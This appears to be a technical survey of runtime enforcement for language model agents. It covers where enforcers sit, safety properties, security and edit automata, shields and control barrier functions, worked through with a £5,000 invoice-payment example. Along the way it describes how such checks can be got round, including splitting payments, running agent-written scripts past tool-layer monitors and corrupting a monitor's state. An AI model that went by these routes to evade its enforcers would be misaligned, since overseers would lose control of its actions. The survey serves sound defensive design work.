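# What Counts as an Action When Enforcing Constraints on Language Model Agents

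## Agents, enforcers and the places where an action could be located

Runtime enforcement checks what a system is about to do while it runs, and allows, blocks or changes it according to a rule. Computer scientists and control engineers developed it for systems whose actions were easy to identify. A security automaton follows a program one step at a time, a shield overrides unsafe choices from a fixed list of moves, and a safety filter corrects a number such as a steering angle. Language model agents have no obvious unit of action. When an agent pays a bill, it produces text, which becomes a function call, then a network request, then operating system operations and, some time later, money in another account. Any of these could count as the action, and a rule that works at one of them may have no effect at another.

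### The agent loop and the enforcer's place in it

Engineers have largely settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the wording of *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). A tool is a function that ordinary software can run on the model's behalf, for instance to search a database, send an email or execute a shell command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the model's instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. That text is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running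 `cat README.md`, which prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final answer.

The model changes nothing outside the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it only emits a structured request, and other code (the developer's or Anthropic's) runs the operation. An enforcer sits between the request and the operation. The term covers any mechanism outside the model that checks proposed actions at run time and can allow, block or change them.

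The
words "outside the model" matter in that definition because developers also write limits into prompts, and companies train models to respect them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that this training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, but that a prompt cannot be an enforcement point because a model complies only with some probability. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the Amazon engineer Brooker argues for a sealed environment whose only opening is a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The environment blocks the agent's other network traffic, so a limit at the gateway holds whatever the prompt contained.

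Enforcers can sit in places other than a gateway. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), intercepts each candidate action before it has outside effects, and returns structured feedback to the agent when it blocks one. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts its enforcer lower down, at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. Tool calls, shell commands and agent-written scripts all cross that edge as the same kinds of file and network operation. The researchers chose this position because a monitor at the tool layer has access only to the actions an agent declares, and so misses what a script does when the agent writes and runs one. Coverage can vary even within one product. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex describes to its model applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own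 limits.

Complete mediation means that every relevant action passes through the enforcer. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses that this includes every attempt, not just the first. According to *CONTINUITY* (2026), whoever deploys the enforcer must achieve this by listing the kinds of effect that need protection and routing every interface that can produce such an effect through the enforcer.

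### Proposals, effects, traces and policies

A *proposal* is what the agent asks to do, before the enforcer has decided. An *effect* is the change in the world, or in data, that an executed action causes. The *commit* is the moment when an effect occurs and the enforcer can no longer prevent it.

A *gate* is an enforcer that must decide on each proposed action before it takes effect. As Ray (2026) defines it in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a gate can allow the action, block it, or substitute another. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes an enforcer that pauses a pending operation before releasing its effects, points out that a blocked call leaves nothing to undo. But an action may be committed well after it is proposed. Hempel and colleagues let their monitor defer a decision as well as release or refuse an effect. For example, the agent can keep working with a private copy while the monitor holds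 a file change. On their view, a monitor can act after the agent proposes something, as long as it does so before the effect becomes irreversible.

A *trace* is the sequence of actions in one run, and a *prefix* is the part of a trace up to some point. Ray writes an action as a type with its data, so `transfer(to, amount)` with a particular payee and sum is one action. Since the possible payees and sums are unlimited, the set of possible actions can be infinite even when the agent has only two tools.

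A *policy* is the rule that separates permitted traces from forbidden ones. Most of what enforcers can guarantee concerns one class of policy, the *safety property*, whose every violation shows at some finite prefix that no continuation can repair. If P is the set of permitted traces, then P is a safety property when, for every trace x,

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\; \forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

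where $x_{\le n}$ is the prefix of x up to its n-th action and y is any continuation. "Never pay more than 5,000" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after the excessive payment takes it out of the trace. "Pay every invoice eventually" is not, because an agent that has not paid today might still pay tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns it into one, although no enforcer can block the deadline from arriving.

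The connection between safety properties and enforcement dates to 2000, when Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program before it takes a forbidden one. He proved that, because such a mechanism can base its decisions only on the steps so far, it can enforce only safety properties (and not all of those). He left open what counts as a step, and his argument works whether it is a memory access, a method call or a higher-level operation.

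A general theory benefits from leaving open what counts as an action, but anyone who builds an enforcer for an agent has to decide. Part of that decision is *granularity*, or how much behaviour counts as one action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent make only certain kinds of web request. A request to read a page can count as one event, or as a name lookup, a connection and an encryption handshake. If these count separately, the policy must explicitly permit each one or the agent cannot load the page.

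### One invoice, followed from tokens to settlement

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its bills and has one rule, which is never to pay more than £5,000. A supplier's invoice for £6,200 arrives, and an employee asks the agent to pay it.

**The tokens.** The model produces its request piece by piece. In an example from Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, the version number 5.3 arrives as a "5" at the end of one fragment and ".3" in the next. The amount on the invoice could arrive the same way, as 62 and then 00. After the first fragment, it looks like a payment of £62. After the second, more digits may still follow, and the currency may come in a later field. The stream can also break off in the middle of an argument if the model reaches its output limit.

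**The finished tool call.** The completed request might be `pay(payee, amount, currency)` with every argument filled in. Brooker's sample policy for this level permits a refund tool to run when the amount is below 500. A similar rule with the company's limit would stop the £6,200 payment. But the developer may have designed the call as `pay_invoice(invoice_id)`, which contains no amount, so the enforcer would have to look up the invoice or decide without it.

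The tool's code translates the agent's call into **the request the bank receives**. Open Banking's *Payment Status* (2026) describes the stages under the British standard that lets outside software instruct banks: the software sets up a consent, the account holder authorises it, and the software submits a payment order. The order names an actual account and a final sum, which differs from the sum in the agent's call if the tool has converted a currency or added a charge. Open Banking's *Payment Initiation API Profile* keeps the status code of the web request separate from the status of the payment order, so a reply that reports success may mean only that the bank has received an instruction.

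To send the request, the program makes system calls, which ask the operating system to open a connection and write bytes to it. System-call tracing can record these operations, but encryption hides what the bytes contain. David and colleagues point out that hooks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, do not by themselves expose even an encrypted web request's method, which indicates whether it reads or submits something. The amount is encrypted too, so an enforcer at this level could cut the agent off from the bank entirely but could not apply a limit of £5,000.

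**The settled payment.** Open Banking tracks an order from "received", through "pending" if checks remain, to the debit of the payer's account and then the credit of the payee's. A bank can reject the payment for insufficient funds, or the receiving bank can block the money. Sometimes the receiving bank accepts a payment but cannot credit it, so the money comes back as a separate incoming payment.

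An immediate payment commits before any money moves, because UK regulations make the instruction irrevocable once the payer has consented to its initiation. If the payment is dated for next week, the customer can still cancel it at the bank within agreed time limits. Two tool calls that differ only in the date can therefore commit at different times.

### One rule, several verdicts

The table shows the company's rule applied at each of these points, first to a single payment of an invoice and then to the same invoice split into two equal payments. Except in the last row, the enforcer checks each action on its own and keeps no record of earlier ones.

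| What counts as the action | One payment of £6,200 | Two payments of £3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | No verdict until the amount is complete | No verdict until each amount is complete |
| Finished tool call | Block | Allow both |
| Request to the bank | Block | Allow both |
| System calls | No verdict, since encryption hides the amount | No verdict |
| Total settled for the invoice | Violation, found after the money has gone | Violation, found after the second payment settles |

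A running total is the obvious way to catch split transfers, but it needs a scope. Ray's version of the rule caps what an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. It would block the second £3,100 transfer on Monday afternoon but allow it on Tuesday morning. The scope must also specify which costs count. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies a travel budget of 2,000 euros to everything the agent has committed to spend, including fees, and lets the agent choose the individual amounts. If the company also counted fees, a £4,990 invoice with a £15 transfer fee would exceed the limit, even though the amount in the tool call is below it.

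Enforcers must also decide how to count pending payments. Suppose the first £3,100 is still pending when the agent proposes the second. An enforcer that counts only settled money has a total of zero, so it allows the second payment and the supplier ends up with £6,200. An enforcer that counts everything ordered blocks the second payment. If the bank then rejects the first for lack of funds, that enforcer has blocked a payment that would have kept within the rule. Both are reasonable readings of the word "pay". Counting orders is more cautious, and the travel budget does the same by counting commitments.

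With a standing order, the problem develops over months. The agent proposes the order once, and the bank accepts it once and then initiates each payment itself on the expected date (Open Banking, *Information flow*, 2026). At £500 a month, no single payment comes near the limit, but the eleventh takes the total past £5,000 without a new tool call for a gate to check.

### Three questions for any candidate action

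The disagreements in the invoice example come from three sources, and each gives a question to ask of any proposed unit of action.

1. Can the enforcer name the action? It needs a description that contains the terms of the rule, here an amount and a payee.
2. Can it stop the action before commit?
3. Does its verdict cover the effect that matters?

An enforcer can pass any one of these tests and fail another. At the level of system calls, it can stop the payment but cannot identify it as a payment. If it reads the bank statement, it can identify the payment and measure the total that the company cares about, but only after the commit. With some tools, an enforcer can be too late much earlier in the process. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers, and says they have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response. An enforcer inside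 that program then gets an accurate record of a search that it could not have prevented.

The finished tool call does well on naming and stopping if its arguments include the amount. It does less well on coverage, because a verdict on one call controls what the company spends only if the enforcer keeps a record of earlier calls and the tool sends the bank what the call specified.

Formal guarantees also depend on naming, stopping and coverage. David and colleagues prove that their monitor keeps an agent within its contract even when an attacker controls the model. They assume that every effect in scope corresponds to a correctly described event (naming) and that every such event reaches the monitor before execution (stopping). The proof does not cover the content of a permitted request, so an allowed message to an allowed address can still carry something harmful in its body.

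## Actions as members of a finite set

When a program can perform only a few actions, a designer can easily list them, give each one a symbol, and write the policy as a rule about sequences of symbols. Classical enforcement theory usually also allows infinitely many symbols, but its standard examples need only a few.

### Security automata

Schneider specifies a policy with a *security automaton*, which consists of a set of states Q, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols I, and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. Before each program step, a monitor feeds the matching symbol to the automaton. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

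Schneider's first example stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file. A version that applies only to confidential files needs two states:

| Current state | `read_public` | `read_confidential` | `send` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | stay | move to Exposed | stay |
| Exposed | stay | stay | no transition |

Suppose the program attempts `send`, `read_public`, `read_confidential`, `read_public`, `send`. The first two steps leave the automaton in Clean. The third moves it to Exposed, and the fourth leaves it there. Exposed has no transition for `send`, so the monitor halts the program before the final message goes out. The two `send` symbols are identical, but the monitor allows only the first because the state records whether the program has read confidential data, which is the only fact about the past that the rule needs.

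The choice of symbols affects the monitor's overhead as well as its verdicts. Schneider notes that if every change in the program's state produces a symbol, the monitor has to run at every machine instruction. If the symbols are file operations, it can run when the program calls the operating system, which interrupts the program anyway. A designer can also filter out symbols that never change the automaton's state, such as `read_public` above. The filter then needs protection too, since a program that corrupts it can evade the monitor.

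### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety properties

Schneider's proof starts from the fact that a monitor can observe only a single run of the program, up to the present step. An enforceable policy must therefore classify each run as good or bad on its own. Some important policies do not, such as one that forbids a secret value from influencing a program's output. Whether the secret has an influence depends on what the output would have been in other runs with a different secret. A monitor cannot enforce that policy exactly, but it can enforce a stricter one that implies it. The no-send rule works this way, so it also blocks harmless messages that contain nothing from the confidential file.

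Next, suppose that some prefix of a run breaks the policy but a continuation would repair it. With the policy "close every file you open", the trace `open` is bad and `open, close` is good. If a monitor allows `open`, the program might stop before closing the file. To be sure of preventing a violation, the monitor has to reject the bad prefix, which also rules out all of its continuations, including the good ones. Finally, any rejection has to happen after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all these conditions.

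In one of Schneider's examples, an automaton can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

The proof implies that several halting monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a designer can write a complicated policy as a collection of simple ones. It also implies that a monitor for a stricter policy enforces any looser one. In the extreme case, a monitor that never lets the program start enforces every safety property, which suggests that preventing violations cannot be the only requirement.

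### Soundness, transparency and edit automata

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, therefore require two things of a monitor. *Soundness* means that everything it outputs obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program attempts, A(σ) the sequence that the monitor lets the world observe, and P the set of permitted sequences. Then

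$$\text{soundness: } A(\sigma) \in P \text{ for every } \sigma \qquad\quad \text{transparency: } \sigma \in P \Rightarrow A(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

The symbol ≅ means "has the same effect as", and the designer has to define it for each system. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. A monitor that is sound but not necessarily transparent enforces its policy *conservatively*. The strictest standard, *precise* enforcement, requires the monitor to be sound and to let each action of a permitted run through before it processes the next.

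Ligatti and colleagues treat the monitor as an editor of the action stream. Like Schneider's monitors, a truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An *edit automaton* can do all three.

By combining suppression with insertion, an edit automaton can hold an action back until a later one arrives. Suppose a warehouse program moves crates between two sites. It calls `remove` to take five crates off the first site's record and `add` to put them on the second's. The policy is that every removal has its matching addition. This is not a safety property, because `remove` alone breaks the policy and a following `add` repairs it. A halting monitor would have to either forbid all transfers or risk a crash that loses five crates from the records. An edit automaton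 can do better:

| Program attempts | State before | Monitor outputs | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `remove` | Settled | nothing | Holding |
| `add` | Holding | `remove`, `add` | Settled |
| `remove` | Settled | nothing | Holding |
| program crashes | Holding | nothing | – |

The records contain one complete transfer and nothing from the unfinished one. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) use the same technique for a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take. They compare the technique to a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all.

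Suppose the program calls `count` between `remove` and `add`, to check how many crates remain at the first site. If the monitor runs `count` while it is still holding `remove`, the answer is five too high. If it holds `count` as well, the program waits forever for the answer and never calls `add`. Holding calls leaves the program's behavior unchanged only if the program needs no answer in the meantime.

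For this reason, Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement for interactive programs, in which an action must return a value before the program can continue. An agent that waits for each tool result before proposing another call is such a program. But precise enforcement removes most of the advantage of editing. Bauer and colleagues proved that if the program can produce any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can precisely enforce only safety properties. Their proof again uses a bad prefix with a good continuation. When the last action of the prefix arrives, the monitor can either allow it, which is unsound if the program then stops, or interfere, which is not transparent if the program was about to continue correctly.

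The monitor can avoid this dilemma with more information about which sequences are possible. If a developer changes the warehouse program so that every run ends with a `stop` symbol, the monitor can let `remove` through immediately, then insert the missing `add` itself if the program reaches `stop` without one. A timeout can serve the same purpose as `stop` for a program that hangs. This works only if the monitor can perform the missing action, and Bauer and colleagues point out that it may not be able to. For instance, if the policy requires a second party's signature on a document, a monitor without that party's private key cannot supply it.

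### Results, clocks and other events

The problem with `count` arises because the theory so far has treated actions as passing in only one direction. Ligatti and Reddy's *mandatory-result automaton* (2010) addresses this. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes the model as distinguishing the program's actions from those of the system it interacts with. The monitor sits between the two and must give the program a result for each action before the program attempts another. In the warehouse, the monitor could pass `count` to the database, receive 40, subtract the five crates whose removal it is holding back, and return 35.

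Because this model treats results as events, a policy can restrict what the program receives as well as what it does. An enforcer built on this model could remove a password from a file before an agent reads it, whereas the no-send automaton can only react after the agent has read the file.

Sometimes a monitor cannot hold an action back and make up a result. In an example that Khoury and Hallé quote from Ligatti's work with other colleagues, a monitor has to send an email to get a genuine reply. It therefore cannot pretend to send the email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should never have gone out.

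Other events are outside the monitor's control from the start. To address this problem, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) returns to Schneider's theory and divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can record but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable, as are many administrative changes, such as another system granting a user a new role.

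Basin and colleagues compare a policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failed attempt with one that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Both are safety properties by the usual definition. A monitor can enforce the login rule by counting ticks after a failure and refusing logins until enough have passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because the trace is still acceptable three ticks after a request with no delivery, and the monitor cannot prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

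Basin and colleagues separate the two cases by strengthening the definition of a safety property. Every violation must have an irreparable finite prefix *that does not end in an only-observable action*. A forbidden login meets this condition, but a missed deadline does not. Schneider had noticed the same difficulty with limits on waiting time. A monitor can enforce a limit measured in execution steps, because halting the program stops the count, but it cannot enforce one measured in seconds.

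Basin and colleagues show that software can check in advance whether a policy is enforceable if a finite automaton can describe the policy. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For policies that need a context-free grammar, the kind used to describe nested brackets, no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

Khoury and Hallé go further and separate the power to prevent an action from the power to perform it. They reserve "controllable" for actions with which a monitor can do both:

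| | Monitor can insert it | Monitor cannot insert it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can suppress it** | Controllable: opening a file | Suppressible: decrypting a file |
| **Monitor cannot suppress it** | Insertable: a delay before a request | Observable: a clock tick |

These categories depend on the monitor's position and privileges as well as on the action. For example, a monitor can insert a signature only if it holds the signing key.

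### Shields

Cassar (2018) observes in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that whoever writes an edit automaton has to work out where to suppress actions and where to insert them. Cassar's alternative is to write only the rule, as a logical formula, and generate the monitor from it automatically. Designers also generate *shields* from a rule, but they add a model of the environment so that the shield can act before a violation becomes unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

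Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 as a way to enforce safety properties on a system while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which a learner discovers by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its running example is a learner that controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

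The designer computes the shield before the learner starts:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton with safe and unsafe states.
2. Write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, that describes how the environment can respond to each action. It can leave out everything that does not affect safety, such as the heater's energy use.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses an observation, here the water level, and the system chooses an action. The system loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state.
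4. Find the *winning region* W, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method begins with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes any from which the environment can force play out of the set.
5. In game state g, after observation l, permit exactly the actions that keep play inside W:

$$\text{safe}(g,l) = \{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

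For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second, so from 93 litres the level could reach 99, and from 94 it could hit the limit. At the low end, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3 litres. A shield, like Basin's monitor, cannot stop time or the outflow. This one works because the model bounds the outflow and the shield can open the valve itself.

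Designers can attach a shield in two places. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose first, and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranking, and the post-shield then takes the highest-ranked safe action. A post-shield works with a learner whose behaviour is already fixed and that has no information about the shield, but it has to stay in place after training. If the learner receives the substitute's reward for its own unsafe choice, training does not discourage that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in what the learner has learned even if it receives a penalty for them.

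Both kinds of shield rely on the set of actions being finite. Software can then test every action in every state of the model and store the results in a table. This is impossible when the action is a steering angle that can take any value in a range.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, at least one safe action is always available while the model holds. Play starts in the winning region, where every state has an action that keeps play inside the region whatever the environment does next. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both results depend on the abstraction being accurate. If the real tank drains faster than the model allows, the game counts as won, because the system only has to cope with environments that fit the model. In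 the tank example, the shield then permits every action from that point on.

More recent shields accept some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

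Here s′ ranges over the possible next states, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any behaviour can achieve from s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold, such as 0.05. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky. With risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it would permit only the first action, whose risk is four times the threshold, so the threshold's guarantee would no longer hold.

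With a post-shield, the user chooses the fallback action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest doing nothing, braking, taking the safest action available, or taking the safe action to which the learner assigns the highest value. None of these is a good default everywhere, since even braking, which is sensible on most roads, is dangerous on a railway crossing.

Researchers have developed the theory of shields much further than its applications. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this partly to a lack of convenient software, a gap their library fills, and partly to the work of modelling. Someone has to write an abstract model of the environment in a specialised language, decide which details matter for safety, and supply a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. Their tools generate these models automatically for a family of small grid worlds. Language model agents usually work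 in environments such as an email account or a company's network, which have no ready-made list of states from which to generate a model.

### What the classical results assume

Security automata, edit automata and shields all depend on the same assumptions about actions.

1. Each symbol has a fixed meaning. The no-send automaton works only if every way of sending a message produces the symbol `send`. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the designer has to find them all. For an agent with access to a shell, they include any script it can write that opens a network connection.

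2. Every relevant action passes through the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program with direct access to a hardware device, which the monitor cannot intercept. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's code or its record of the current state. Otherwise it could reset the no-send automaton to Clean after reading a confidential file.

3. Actions are atomic and ordered. An automaton reads one symbol at a time, and the monitor decides before each step, never halfway through it. Basin and colleagues assume in their examples that no two actions happen simultaneously. If an agent starts a confidential read and a message in parallel, the verdict of the no-send automaton depends on which symbol arrives first.

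4. Suppression is possible and harmless. Basin and colleagues drop the first half of this assumption for clock ticks and similar events, but they still need the monitor to be able to prevent whatever action causes the violation. The second half can fail even for an action that is easy to block. Bauer and colleagues note that a program may be unable to continue properly if a monitor suppresses one of its actions, for instance a request for input.

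5. A violation is visible in the trace. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may fail to enforce a policy that depends on a value hidden from it. The call `pay_invoice(invoice_id)` creates this problem for the £5,000 limit, because a permitted payment and a forbidden one can look exactly alike in the trace.

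## Actions as continuous control inputs

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a motor's torque or an aircraft's roll rate, control engineers replace the shield's table of safe and unsafe actions with equations that relate a system's inputs to its motion. Their enforcer, called a *safety filter*, uses these equations at run time to calculate which inputs are safe.

### The parts of a safety filter

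Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed the main designs in *The Safety Filter* and found the same three parts in all of them. A *monitor* assesses the input that a controller proposes. A *fallback policy* keeps the system safe, for example by braking to a halt. An *intervention rule* determines whether the filter leaves the proposed input alone, corrects it or switches to the fallback. The controller can be a person, a conventional program or a learned model, because the filter uses only its output.

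Some fighter jets carry a switching filter that prevents crashes into the ground. The filter tracks the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

In model predictive shielding, a filter simulates the fallback to check whether it could still bring the system to a known safe condition, such as a standstill, after each proposed input. If it could, the filter allows the input. If not, the filter switches to the fallback, which it has already checked from the current state. Hsu and colleagues point out that a poor fallback makes this filter intervene more often. If the simulated braking is weak, for example, the filter has to start braking earlier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this type by the set of states in which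 each leaves the proposed input unchanged.

### States from which the system can stay safe

A drone that is flying too fast towards a wall has not crashed, but it may already be too late to stop it. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the states in which the system can go on obeying the rule. If F is the set of failures, such as collisions, then a set of states Ω is a *safe set* when it contains no failures and some policy π can keep the system inside it:

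$$\Omega \cap F = \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x,\pi(x)) \in \Omega \;\text{ for every } x \in \Omega$$

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x when the system applies input u. The winning region of a shield has the same property in a finite game. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposes similar filters for dialogue with language models, treats the drone's problem as the fundamental one in the field.

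Some rules, such as visiting one place before another, depend on the past as well as the present state. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds a filter for these rules by classifying prefixes of a run. A prefix counts as failed if no later inputs could satisfy the rule, much like the irreparable prefixes that define a safety property.

It is usually easy to find some safe set. A robot that never moves will never drive into anything, but it is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The ideal is the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe. A filter based on this set overrides an input only if the input could take the system out of the set, so it interferes as little as possible. But the computation required by the standard method grows exponentially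 with the number of state variables, and the review gives a practical limit of about six. Even the simplified fighter jet model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight. Most filters therefore use a smaller safe set.

### Control barrier functions

Switching at the edge of the safe set can also make the motion jerky. If the controller keeps pushing outwards, the filter repeatedly overrides it and returns control. A *control barrier function* avoids this by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge.

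The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, h qualifies if in every state at least one available input u satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same condition drives it back.

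The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the input that meets the condition and differs least from the proposal:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the proposed input already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value, an operation called *projection*. A computer can find this value quickly when the input enters the system's equations linearly, as it does in many mechanical systems.

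Suppose a vehicle on a straight track must not pass the 10-metre mark. Its position is x and its input is its speed, so dx/dt = u. Let h = 10 − x, the distance left, and let α multiply that distance by a constant a. Since the distance shrinks at speed u, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le a(10 - x)$$

With the vehicle at 8 metres and a = 0.5, the limit is 1 metre per second. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 1 and leaves 0.7 unchanged. The limit falls as the vehicle advances, to 0.5 at 9 metres and 0.25 at 9.5. If the filter recalculates the limit continuously, the vehicle keeps getting closer to the mark but never passes it.

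### How long one action lasts

Digital controllers do not recalculate continuously. They choose an input, hold it for a while and then choose again. Here is what happens if the vehicle at 8 metres holds the corrected speed of 1 metre per second:

| Holding time | Position at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 metres | Safe |
| 2 seconds | 10 metres | Exactly at the limit |
| 3 seconds | 11 metres | Violation |

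The filter gave the same verdict on the same speed in every row. If the vehicle travels at the maximum permitted speed for T seconds, the distance left at the end is

$$(10 - x) - aT(10 - x) = (1 - aT)(10 - x)$$

which is negative whenever aT is greater than 1. The guarantee therefore holds only if **a times the holding time is at most 1**. The action that matters is "1 metre per second for three seconds", and a filter that checks only the speed has checked half of it.

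After the violation, the filter reverses the vehicle. The limit at 11 metres is −0.5, so three seconds later the vehicle is at 9.5 metres. If the controller still outputs a forward speed of 3, the vehicle overshoots again, to 10.25 metres. Each error is half the size of the last, but the second overshoot still breaks the rule that the vehicle must never pass 10 metres.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) shows how to correct the condition for general systems. One of its theorems replaces a with γ/T, where γ is at most 1, and subtracts a safety margin. The margin grows with the holding time and with how quickly the rate of change of h can vary between decisions. In the vehicle example, h changes at a constant rate while the speed is constant, so the margin is zero and the theorem gives exactly the rule aT ≤ 1. A designer who has to use three-second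 cycles can lower a to 1/3, which makes the vehicle approach more slowly. The limit at 8 metres is then two thirds of a metre per second, which takes the vehicle to 10 metres and no further.

The holding time can also appear explicitly in the rule. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, discuss a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x with speed v, can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and makes its next decision within T seconds. It may accelerate only if

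$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 metres per second, with A and B both equal to 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 71 metres of clear track before it can accelerate if control decisions are one second apart, and 175 metres if they are five seconds apart.

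The standing order in the invoice example has the same structure, so its approval needs a duration as well as an amount.

### Nearest actions and partial corrections

Projection works because speeds have distances between them. If the controller requests a speed of 3, a speed of 1 is closer than 0 and so preserves more of what the controller intended. The symbols of a security automaton have no such order, and neither `read_public` nor doing nothing is obviously closer to `send`. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a designer may be unable to define a distance between discrete actions, which will matter when an enforcer tries to repair a forbidden tool call.

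In a continuous range, a filter can also mix two actions. Singletary and colleagues tested this on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. Their filter combines the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here h measures how much room the backup manoeuvre would leave, and the constant β sets how early the filter starts to intervene. λ is close to 0 far from every limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.25 while the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second to the left and the backup commands 20 to the right, the filter commands a left roll of 10 degrees per second.

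The aircraft completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one flight the filter enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits as λ fluctuated. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but they thought it more important to leave the pilot some.

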